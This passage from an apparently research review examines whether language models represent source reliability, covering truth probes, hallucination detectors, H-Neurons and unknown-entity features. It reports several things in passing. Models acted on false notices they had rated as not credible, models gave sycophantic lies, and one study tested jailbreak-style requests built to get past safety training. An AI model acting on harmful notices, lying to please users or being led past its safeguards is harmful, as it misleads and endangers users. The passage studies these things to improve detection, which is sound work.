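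Of the evidence from trained models, this comes closest to showing a reliability feature, because the signal tracks the source and affects the model's judgement. But the model may have learned the signal from text *about* these outlets. It could learn the National Enquirer's well-documented reputation from an encyclopedia, for example, without training on the tabloid's articles. The signal also depends on identifying the publisher. A web address worked much like a name, but a famous journalist's byline and an expert's endorsement had little effect in the main model. A model's own fabrication has no publisher, so it would lack an obvious cue for this signal.

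### How context moves truth directions

Truth directions might seem to offer a way around such cues, but their readings also depend on the surrounding text.

Some dependence on context is desirable. For example, "The children are wet" is a more plausible description of a picture if the previous sentence mentions children playing in water. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured this dependence by putting premises before statements and tracking the probability that a probe assigned to each statement. In one test, they trained a probe on Llama 2 7B's activations for answers to school science questions without any premises. The probe assigned the answers an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting premises.

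An unrelated premise, or one replaced with random characters, also shifted the probe's probability by about as much as a relevant premise did. On the science questions, training the probe on text with premises reduced the effect of these irrelevant premises to between about two-fifths and two-thirds of the effect of a relevant one.

Schouten and colleagues also changed the activations of Llama 2 13B. When they moved the representation of a premise towards "false", the probability of a statement that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. So representing one sentence as false can change how a model represents later ones, but the experiment doesn't show that a model represents its own fabrications as false.

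In a comparison of two versions of OLMo 7B, the later layers of the instruction-tuned version were more likely to represent a premise as true, even when it conflicted with the model's own assessment. An assistant may therefore be worse than a base model at representing a confident false statement in its context as false.

#### Directions that invert during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to general yes-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers, the first version of the probe scored the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones. They then added opposite-day examples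 to the training data so that the probe had to identify the facts regardless of which answer the prompt called for.

They then replayed prepared conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the assistant discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. For each set of questions, the researchers computed a margin:

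margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

φ is the probe's score before its conversion into a probability. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are the other way round, it subtracts 3.

The margin stayed positive for general facts in both conversations but became negative for questions about the topic under discussion, so the probe now rated false answers as factual and factual ones as false. After the chakra conversation, Gemma's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The probe's readings also inverted in a conversation that Gemma generated itself. The effect was weaker in a model with 12 billion parameters and small in one with 4 billion.

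These results fit a direction that represents what the current speaker takes to be true better than one that marks truth independently of context. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed the readings, presumably because someone telling such a story doesn't believe it. The researchers likewise think that the model is playing a role rather than changing its beliefs.

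The probe may instead follow whichever answer the model is inclined to give, since its output and the model's answers changed together. The opposite-day training rules out only one version of this explanation. The researchers tested few conversations, and they read the activations after the answer, so they could not easily test whether the direction influences the answer. The question of whether a model is conscious is also an awkward test of factuality, although the questions about chakras are less ambiguous.

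Even if the direction does depend on the speaker, it isn't a reliability feature. The probe rated the chakra enthusiast's claims as factual, whereas a reliability feature would mark the enthusiast as a poor source. A general measure of reliability would presumably also have affected how the model represents basic science. The results look more like Andreas's encyclopedia, where a model represents what each author believes without marking any author as right.

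A direction that tracks the speaker's beliefs would probably fail to detect fabrications. When a model makes up a physicist's birthday, it usually writes as an author who would believe the date, so the direction should represent the date as true. This is a prediction, since Lampinen and colleagues didn't test fabricated facts of this kind.

### Recognising a poor source and acting on it

A model can recognise that a text is unreliable and still repeat it. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. Each document had a web address and a matching style, such as that of an encyclopedia article or fan fiction. The prompt told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to admit when they did not know the answer.

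When a piece of fan fiction was the only document with an answer, GPT-4o gave that answer 99.8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% of the time. When an encyclopedia article contradicted the story, their error rates fell to 24.3% and 6.7%. All of the models could state which sources were better when asked separately. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are probably out of date.

Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that models must learn to distinguish sources mainly from superficial features of style, because pretraining documents usually come without source labels. Consistent with this, the models made more errors on pairs of real news articles, which resembled each other more closely than an encyclopedia resembles fan fiction. However, that comparison also changed the subject matter and the kinds of source, so it doesn't isolate the effect of style.

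Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, tested more directly whether models act on their own credibility judgements. They wrote 196 false notices, such as payment demands or incorrect schedule information, and asked five models to rate each one's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked the model to act on the notice, using simulated tools for payments, messages and calendars. Even when a model had rated a notice 3 or lower, it carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

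Adding typical signs of a scam to the notices lowered the average rating by 0.96 points but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. Changing the request had a much larger effect. When the user merely forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions on notices rated 3 or lower fell from 67% to 27%. Much of the gap between ratings and actions therefore seems to come from obeying the user. Some of the false schedules were also impossible to check, so following an explicit instruction wasn't always unreasonable.

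Kanaan and colleagues analyzed the models' stated ratings, not their activations, but the results suggest a problem for experiments that do examine activations. Harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average when the models were not asked for a rating, so being asked about credibility changes how a model then treats a text. Liao and Cao took their readings immediately after asking whether a source was credible. The signal they found may be weaker when a model has some other task, and models are not ordinarily asked to assess the credibility of their own sentences while writing them.

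## Whether probes trained on other text detect a model's own fabrications

Training a probe on text that someone else wrote and applying it to the model's own output would directly test the second claim, that a reliability feature registers "unreliable" when the model itself fabricates. Several groups have tried something similar, with training text ranging from simple test sentences to long answers by other models. Nearly all of them labelled the text as true or false, or as supported or unsupported, rather than by its source, so their probes could succeed without detecting reliability. Their results still give an idea of how well a signal learned from text a model reads carries over to text it writes.

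### Statements written for the purpose

In an early test of this kind, Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b, a model from 2022, true statements, had it write another sentence after each one, and kept the 245 sentences that made a checkable factual claim. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025). A classifier trained on purpose-written statements had an AUC of 0.77 on the generated sentences when it used the model's last layer, but only 0.61 when it used activations from BERT, an older and smaller model that had not written the sentences.

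However, the classifier gave most of the generated sentences a high probability of being true. Its accuracy was 64% with the usual cut-off of 0.5. Raising the cut-off to about 0.89 increased accuracy to 73%, but a developer has to label some of the model's own output to find the right cut-off.

Servedio and colleagues also argue that many of the original false statements were too easy, such as one about zebras flying. For the statement that tantalum has the symbol Ta, the original false version gave Cs. To make harder false statements, they substituted every other symbol, measured how probable each sentence was under the model, and chose the false version from those about as probable as the true one. For Llama 2 7B, this produced Tm. A classifier trained on the original statements was 74% accurate on the harder ones, compared with about 83% on statements of the original kind.

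The results were much worse for answers the models wrote themselves. Servedio and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7b each trivia question ten times and kept only the questions the model got right about half the time. Classifiers trained on these answers and tested on questions from a different quiz site were right 56% to 59% of the time on average, depending on the model and layer. Guessing would give about 50%. Classifiers trained on the purpose-written statements also did poorly.

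This test is informative because the right and wrong answers come from the same questions, so a probe can't pass it by detecting that the model knows little about the subject. Other probes may get much of their accuracy that way. If the truth signal comes from comparing the text with a stored answer, as Ravfogel and colleagues proposed, these errors should be relatively easy to detect, because the model has at least partly learned the right answer. But a model that is right only half the time may have several competing answers and nothing definite to compare the text with.

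Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, had more success with a newer model. They trained probes on simple statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols, and applied them to Llama 3.1 8B's own answers to trivia questions. Overall, 55.3% of the answers were right. The best probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were right. These figures imply that it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

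A direction learned only from other people's sentences can therefore carry over to a model's own output to some extent. But Bao and colleagues did not limit the test to questions whose answers the model had partly learned, so familiarity could explain much of the gain. The choice of model probably matters too. When they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on their negations, the probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B but worked on four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Servedio and colleagues may therefore have got poor results partly because they used weak models.

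Another experiment by Bao and colleagues suggests that these probes detect truth rather than reliability. The researchers put five worked examples before each question from a multiple-choice exam. The probes gave almost the same results when the last three examples were wrong as when all five were right. A feature that tracked the reliability of the whole document should have changed after three wrong answers in a row. A uniform drop in the probes' scores would not have changed the AUC, but it should have changed their calibration, which the researchers also measured.

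### Edited text

An otherwise accurate document with one altered detail is closer to real writing than a list of test sentences. An early study, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023), compared probes trained on edited text with probes trained on Llama 2 13B's own errors. The model had to summarise a news article, use a given fact in a conversation, or turn a list of attributes into a restaurant description. In these tasks, a hallucination is anything that the source material doesn't support. In one conversation, the given fact was that three consecutive strikes in bowling are called a "turkey", but the model wrote that it takes four.

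As artificial errors, the researchers used news summaries that people had edited to contradict the article. For the other two tasks, they altered the source material so that a human-written response no longer matched it. The table gives F1 scores for detecting responses that contain a hallucination.

| Task | Trained and tested on edits | Trained and tested on the model's errors | Trained on edits, tested on the model's errors | Guessing on the model's errors |
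|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Conversations | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The last column shows the F1 score for random flagging at the rate that maximizes it. This score is high when hallucinations are common. For example, 54% of the restaurant descriptions contained a hallucination, so flagging every description gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.54 / (1 + 0.54), or 0.70.

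A probe could therefore be almost perfect on edited text and no better than guessing on the model's own errors. Edited text was more useful as training data for news summaries, even though there was less of it. But a probe trained on the model's own summaries scored only 0.17 on edited ones. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that different annotation instructions may have contributed to this.

One likely reason for the losses is that edits are less probable under the model than its own errors. CH-Wang and colleagues generated text by choosing each token from the model's two most probable, so the model's own errors contain only likely tokens. Edits can contain improbable words, and a probe trained on edits can do well by detecting those words. A probe trained on text from unreliable websites would have the same problem, because the model didn't generate that text either.

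#### An observer model

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) reported much higher scores in *A Single Direction of Truth*. They used an "observer", a model that reads a source text followed by a continuation it did not write. For news articles, a GPT-4.1 model replaced one sentence of each summary with either an accurate sentence or one containing a made-up detail. They also created 2,000 short stories whose last sentence either fitted the plot or contradicted it, for example by saying that a bald man went for a haircut. A linear probe used the observer's activations at the final full stop.

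With Gemma 2 9B as the observer, the F1 score was 0.99 on one set of news articles and 0.97 on another. On the stories it was 0.75, and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter version. If half the examples contain an error, as the paired design implies, flagging every example would give an F1 score of 0.67, so the result for the stories is much weaker than for the news.

The news scores probably depend partly on superficial cues. GPT-2 small, a very weak model from 2019, and a baseline that only measured how many of the summary's words and phrases were missing from the article both reached 0.78 on the first set of articles. The same model also wrote the accurate and made-up sentences under different instructions, which could have given them different styles. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such artificial errors may make the detector look better than it is.

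They also tested whether the direction, which was learned from another model's text, affects how often Gemma 2 2B hallucinates. They added it to the model's activations once, at the start of a summary, and had GPT-4.1 check the summaries for hallucinations. With strong steering towards "hallucinated", 86% of the summaries contained a hallucination, compared with 35% with equally strong steering the other way.

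However, the push away from hallucination also made 84% of the summaries repetitive, compared with fewer than 5% after the opposite push. When the researchers applied a similar probe to ordinary text, it scored repetitive passages lowest. The direction may therefore mainly separate repeating what is already in the context from adding something new. A repetitive summary has few opportunities to invent anything, but this is unrelated to the reliability of a source.

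### Text written by other models

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used errors that models made in realistic answers. They asked five models for detailed answers about subjects such as famous people, scientific topics and court cases, and had Claude Sonnet 4 check the names, dates and citations by searching the web. Many of the errors are fabrications, so this experiment is more relevant to the second claim than an experiment on summaries is.

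For each of five models, Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on the model's own answers and then tested it on the other four models' answers, which the first model read as input. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the figure for the model's own answers, which was about 0.87 to 0.90. Besides a linear probe, they trained small additions to the model's weights, so the result shows what a slightly modified model can learn to detect, some of which the original may not represent. But CH-Wang and colleagues had found something similar with unmodified models. Probes on Llama 2 7B and 70B detected hallucinations in the 13B model's text about as well as probes on the 13B model did.

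A model apparently doesn't need to have written a text for a probe on its activations to detect the errors. The hypothesis would predict this, because a reliability feature should respond to unreliable text whoever wrote it. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly detect features of factuality that are common to different models. Such features could have two quite different origins:

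- The signal may be in the text. Fabricated passages might, for instance, combine confident detail with generic names in a way that any competent model can recognise.
- The models may have the same gaps in their knowledge. They train on much the same web pages, so a person unknown to Llama is probably unknown to Mistral too, and a familiarity feature would respond in both.

The effects of model size slightly support the shared-gaps explanation. All the probes did better on answers from smaller models than from larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model states correct facts that a smaller one never learned, and that a probe on the smaller model has difficulty recognising these as correct. However, larger models may also write more convincing fabrications. The probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached an AUC of 0.875 on solutions to mathematical problems, where unfamiliar names are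 not the difficulty, which suggests that familiarity is not the whole explanation.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by using models whose training data has different gaps. Suppose model A's training data covers one group of people, model B's covers another, and B reads biographies written by A. The table shows how likely a probe on B would be to flag each kind of biography.

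| Biography written by A | If the signal is in the text | If the probe detects unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, about someone only A knows | unlikely | likely |
| Fabricated, about someone only B knows | likely | unlikely |
| Fabricated, about someone neither knows | likely | likely |

The most useful comparison is between accurate biographies of people only model A has information on and fabricated biographies of people neither model has information on. Model B has no information on either group, so if a probe on B can still tell the biographies apart, the signal must be in the text.

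### The model's own errors

Training a probe on the model's own errors avoids the mismatch between edited and natural text. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, did this with four models and ten datasets on subjects including trivia, mathematics and common sense. They found the signal was strongest at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia questions, the AUC was 0.85 at those words and 0.71 at the end of the response. Servedio and colleagues used the last token of each sentence, which could explain part of their poor result. But the gap was only 0.02 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the choice of token does not always matter.

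Orgad and colleagues also used a probe trained on the same dataset to choose between answers to a single question. They sampled 30 answers from the model and picked the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. This improved accuracy on all three datasets, in some cases by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where the model had no clear preference for the right answer. The model's familiarity with the subject is the same for all 30 answers, so the probe must have detected something other than familiarity.

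The probes could also predict how the model's answers would vary. They identified questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer with AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.67. Imitated falsehoods would usually be repeated in this way, while fabrications should more often vary, like the different titles that chatbots gave for Kalai's dissertation. Probes may therefore detect fabrications more easily than imitated falsehoods, although they could just be detecting the model's uncertainty.

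Probes trained on one dataset transferred poorly to others. They usually beat chance, but rarely beat a simple score computed without a probe from the model's output for the answer tokens. The AUCs, like Pradhan and Goley's scores, count reversed rankings as successes, which makes transfer look better than it was. Probes transferred best between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent truth in several skill-specific ways.

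### One truth direction or several

If a model's errors in trivia have little in common with its errors in mathematics, a probe trained on text from conspiracy sites may be unlikely to detect a birthday the model invented. Transfer would be more plausible if a general truth direction exists, though such a direction is not itself a reliability feature.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* that earlier probes had failed to transfer because their training data was too narrow. A probe on Llama 2 7B trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that benchmark but 54% accurate on eight other datasets. When they trained probes on 41 datasets, accuracy on kinds of task not in the training data rose to about 70%, compared with 65% when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. Probe accuracy reached 77% with Mistral 7B. Ten examples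 from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each.

This is reasonable evidence for a general direction in text that a model reads, but we can infer little from it about a model's own fabrications. The wrong answers were incorrect options from multiple-choice questions, altered details, or falsehoods written by GPT models. Orgad and colleagues tested errors that the models made themselves, which may be one reason they reached the opposite conclusion.

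*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that both sides are right, because a model has some general truth directions and some that work only for particular subjects. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fictional worlds and ethics, but were close to chance (AUCs of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data together did well on everything, including the sycophantic lies. Poor transfer between datasets therefore doesn't prove that no general direction exists.

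But a probe can work across subjects even if the model has no general truth feature. Suppose truth shifts activations only along one axis in statements about cities and only along another in statements about films. A probe that adds the two coordinates will work for both subjects, although the model represents truth separately for each. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of this sort. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B, most subject-specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it.

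They also found a way to predict whether a probe will transfer. Two probes can have quite different weights and still agree on real data, because the activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Their measure takes this into account:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test data. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1, the measure gives (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

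Researchers could use the measure to check the second claim quickly. They could train one probe to separate reliable from unreliable documents and another to separate a model's accurate statements from its fabrications, then compare the two using activations from the model's own output. Ying and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their tests on the model's own output were about lying, and a model that lies usually has a better answer available, unlike one that fabricates a birthday.

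In their comparison of base models with assistants, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.62 in the version trained as an assistant. If the same happens with fabrications, a test of the second claim would be more likely to succeed on a base model.

#### Probes in persona coordinates

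Another way to improve transfer may be to limit a probe to the model's representation of the kind of author it is imitating. If the persona hypothesis is right and models have such a representation, the probe should be less likely to learn the quirks of its training data. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried this with deception and sycophancy. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer the same questions while playing eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a fact checker), and a default assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

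The most important direction cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and the default assistant was close to the honest group. Mahadik and Skapars then trained probes on each response's positions along the three most important directions, instead of on its full activations. These probes transferred better than ordinary probes between most pairs of datasets, especially where ordinary probes had done badly, but they did worse on a few pairs where transfer was already good.

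This is encouraging for the hypothesis because directions derived from characters helped classify the model's behaviour in other situations. Mahadik and Skapars mention hallucination only as a possible extension. Their deceptive characters would also be a poor match for it, since a spin doctor hides facts he knows, while a model that fabricates a citation has no facts to hide. A hoaxer or a careless gossip columnist might be a better match. Even then, the probe's training text would come from a model playing a role, so it would show only indirectly what the model had learned from unreliable human authors.

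### The missing experiment

No study appears to have trained a probe on documents from reliable and unreliable human sources and then tested it on the same model's fabrications. This would be the most direct test of the second claim, and it would not require any new methods. A version that controls for truth and familiarity could work as follows:

1. Collect pages on the same topics from many websites whose accuracy fact-checkers have rated. Remove names and addresses that identify the site. Keep only passages whose claims are true, so that a truth direction can't separate the two groups.
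2. Train a linear probe on a base model's activations to predict whether a passage comes from a reliable site. Test it on sites that were not in the training data.
3. Have the same model write short biographies of obscure real people and check every statement. Match each fabricated statement with an accurate one about an equally obscure person.
4. Apply the probe to these statements without retraining it or adjusting it to the model's style.

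With 500 statements of each kind, a probe with no useful information would have an AUC between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of tests, so the experiment could detect even a weak effect. An AUC in that range would count strongly against the second claim for this kind of fabrication. If the probe worked only when the accurate statements were about better-known people, it would probably be detecting familiarity. A clearly higher AUC on the matched statements would support the claim if a classifier given only the text did worse. If that classifier did equally well, the signal would be in the wording, and the experiment would not show that the model represents it as unreliability.

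A probe trained only on true passages might learn little more than style, so the researchers should also train one on a normal mixture of true and false passages. If the second probe detected fabrications and the first did not, the second would more likely be responding to the truth of a passage than to the reliability of its source.

If the feature influences what the model writes, steering it towards "reliable" should reduce fabrications without making the text repetitive, as steering did to Gemma's text, and without just making the model write less. The researchers could also repeat the test on a small model trained only on reliable text. If the hypothesis about the feature's origin is right, the probe should not detect that model's fabrications.

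## What hallucination features represent: unreliability, unfamiliarity or compliance

Other researchers have studied the second claim in the opposite direction, starting with a model's own wrong answers. They find the features that predict these answers, then try to work out what those features represent. Because of how it was found, such a feature is active during hallucination. To support the second claim, it must also represent unreliability. Two other plausible candidates are unfamiliarity with the subject and compliance, meaning that the model is giving the user an answer whether or not it has one.

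### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Each layer of a model contains a feedforward network with thousands of neurons. For every token, each neuron computes a number, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the network's output. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the neurons whose contributions best predict a wrong answer. They measured the contribution of neuron j as

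contribution = |vⱼ| / |v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ|

where vⱼ is the vector that the neuron adds and the bars stand for length. If a network had only two neurons, and they added (3, 0) and (0, 4), its output would be (3, 4), which has a length of 5. The two contributions would be 0.6 and 0.8. The measure records how strongly a neuron acts but not in which direction, so it gives no hint of what the neuron represents.

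Gao and colleagues asked each model questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, never declining to answer. They averaged each neuron's contribution over the words that gave the answer and, separately, over the rest of the response. They trained a linear classifier to output 1 for the answer words of wrong responses and 0 for everything else. This labeling discourages the classifier from choosing neurons that are active in any factual claim.

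The training also penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes nearly all of them to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons that keep a positive weight H-Neurons. These made up 0.001% to 0.035% of a model's neurons. Gemma 3 4B, for example, had about 35 out of 348,160.

The researchers tested the classifiers on new trivia questions, biomedical questions from the BioASQ dataset, and questions about things that don't exist, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap". For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

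| Model | Trivia | Biomedical | Invented entities | Invented entities, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 75.5% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% | 69.5% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% | 71.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 66.0% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 74.3% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

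On trivia and biomedical questions, where half the answers were wrong, the H-Neurons outperformed the random neurons by about 11 to 20 percentage points in most cases and by 7 at worst. Gao and colleagues write that the H-Neurons did better in every setting, but in Llama 3.1 8B they did worse than random neurons on invented entities. Invented entities are the purest case of fabrication in the experiment, so this result suggests that neurons that predict wrong trivia answers need not respond to pure fabrication.

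The high scores on invented entities are also hard to interpret. A question about a medicine that doesn't exist has no right answer, so the only faithful response is to decline. A classifier can therefore score well on such questions by flagging every confident answer, without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

Another problem is that the questions in the training data that a model always gets right will tend to be about well-known subjects, and those it always gets wrong about obscure ones. A neuron that tracked only familiarity would therefore separate the two groups fairly well. When Servedio and colleagues controlled for familiarity, their classifiers did only slightly better than guessing.

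### Compliance

To find out what H-Neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was running. A factor of 0 switches a neuron off, and a factor of 3 triples its effect. They ran four tests:

- Questions with a false premise, such as one about the feathers of cats.
- Questions that come with false information, for instance about Marie Curie.
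- Correct answers that the user then challenges with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- Requests for harmful information, worded to get around the model's safety training.

A larger factor generally made the models more likely to accept the premise, adopt the false information, abandon the right answer or provide the harmful information. Each increase of 1 in the factor raised the rate by an average of about 3.0 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Raising the factor from 0 (switched off) to 3 (tripled) would therefore add about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. The rise was uneven, and in Gemma 3 4B the tendency to give in to a challenge first rose and then fell.

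Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. In their view, a model invents a manufacturer for a medicine because the user asked for one. The breadth of the effect is good evidence for something like this, since unfamiliarity would not explain why the same neurons make a model more willing to help build a weapon. But tripling the activations of any set of neurons could disturb a model, which might also make it abandon correct answers. The four tests would be more convincing alongside the same tests on random neurons.

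Compliance alone also does not explain why the neurons predict errors. The model gave an answer in every training example, so a feature that represented only compliance would be equally active for right and wrong answers. Because the two groups differ in whether the model had learned the answer, the neurons may represent something like answering without the needed knowledge, which combines compliance with unfamiliarity.

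That description also fits some unreliable authors, such as forum users who answer every question regardless of what they know. If a model learned the pattern from them, H-Neurons could be a kind of reliability feature after all. A simple test would be to run the classifier while the model reads a tabloid article and an encyclopedia entry. Neither text contains a request, so the classifier's output should differ clearly between them if the neurons represent unreliability, but not if they represent compliance. Gao and colleagues studied the neurons only while models were responding to prompts.

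### Present after pretraining

Gao and colleagues also asked whether the neurons come from pretraining or from later training as an assistant. They applied the classifiers they had trained on the assistants, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. The classifiers predicted wrong answers better than chance for all six models on three sets of questions, with AUCs above 0.86 for the Mistral models on trivia. They did not repeat the test with invented entities.

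Assistant training had also changed the neurons' weights little. In Mistral Small, the H-Neurons had changed less than about 97% of all neurons. In the Gemma and Llama models, the corresponding average was above 58%, compared with 50% for a typical neuron.

This is reasonable evidence that the neurons form during pretraining, but it doesn't show that unreliable text produced them. All of a base model's training is pretraining, so the timing can't identify which part of the data was responsible. Even a model trained only on accurate text would make errors, as Kalai and colleagues proved, and its activations would presumably differ between recalling a fact and guessing one. Neurons that track this difference would predict wrong answers in a base model just as H-Neurons do.

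Gao and colleagues attribute the neurons to the training objective, which rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true. This explanation doesn't depend on how many falsehoods the training data contains. To test whether unreliable text matters, researchers would have to pretrain otherwise identical models on different amounts of it and compare the resulting neurons.

### A re-examination of the neurons

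Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated part of this work on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They again compared questions that a model always answered correctly with questions that it never did. Between two and nine neurons were enough to predict which was which:

| Questions | AUC, Gemma 3 4B | AUC, MedGemma 4B |
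|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Biomedical | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Web searches | 0.63 | 0.61 |

So detection still works, although only weakly for questions taken from web searches. For trivia and biomedical questions, Cavus and colleagues report larger gaps over their baseline than the original study did, but they compare AUCs with accuracies, so the gap sizes are not comparable. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, so their classifiers may partly be detecting refusals.

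Switching off the H-Neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small but statistically significant change. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one point of the 2.4-point drop is specific to the H-Neurons. In MedGemma, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7% with the H-Neurons off, but rose to 50.4% with random neurons off.

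Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation that the neurons, as a group, influence the model's behaviour. But if the neurons caused hallucinations, switching them off should have made answers more accurate, and accuracy fell. Reduced compliance could explain the drop, because a less compliant model would decline more often and the scoring treats a refusal as an error. General damage to the model would also explain it, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for this. They also did not repeat the four compliance tests.

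Their main criticism concerns the choice of neurons. When two neurons carry almost the same signal, the penalty on the weights encourages the classifier to keep one and drop the other, and small differences in the data determine which. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one dropped neuron. When the researchers resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the overlap between two sets of neurons (the number they shared, divided by the number in either) averaged 0.45 to 0.69. With a different penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original choices ranked among the top neurons.

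No neuron was selected for all three kinds of question, yet a classifier trained on trivia had an AUC of 0.87 on biomedical questions. The signal is evidently spread over many neurons, and each selection is only a sample of them. Researchers therefore can't determine what the signal represents by examining a few neurons, since a different sample might suggest a different interpretation.

### Known and unknown entities

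Unfamiliarity has more direct support, because researchers have found features that track it and have changed a model's behaviour by steering them. Ferrando and colleagues, whose features for LeBron James and the non-existent Wilson Brown came up earlier, searched the base version of Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Each feature received a score:

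score = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active

A feature that is active on 80% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones scores 0.75. The researchers calculated each feature's score separately for the four types of entity and chose the feature with the highest minimum score, so that they would not pick one that responded only to obscure songs. They searched for a known-entity feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features were in the middle layers. The one for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan", on the film "20 Angry Men" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

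These features also affect the assistant version of the model. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question about unknown entities, and could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights so that the model could no longer write to this feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. The model normally retrieves facts about an entity through later layers' attention to its name, and the feature seems to work by reducing that attention. Since the researchers had found the features in the base model, they suggest that assistant training repurposed an existing mechanism.

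In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related circuit in Claude, the company's assistant. A "can't answer" signal is on by default, and features for known entities switch it off. The researchers suggested that hallucinations often occur when these features switch the signal off by mistake, which could happen when a name is familiar but the model has almost no information about it.

If unfamiliarity makes an assistant decline to answer, as in this circuit, the remaining hallucinations will tend to be those where the model wrongly treats the subject as familiar. A detector based on a familiarity feature would miss these. It should work better on a base model, or on an assistant that hardly ever declines.

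#### Confabulation directions

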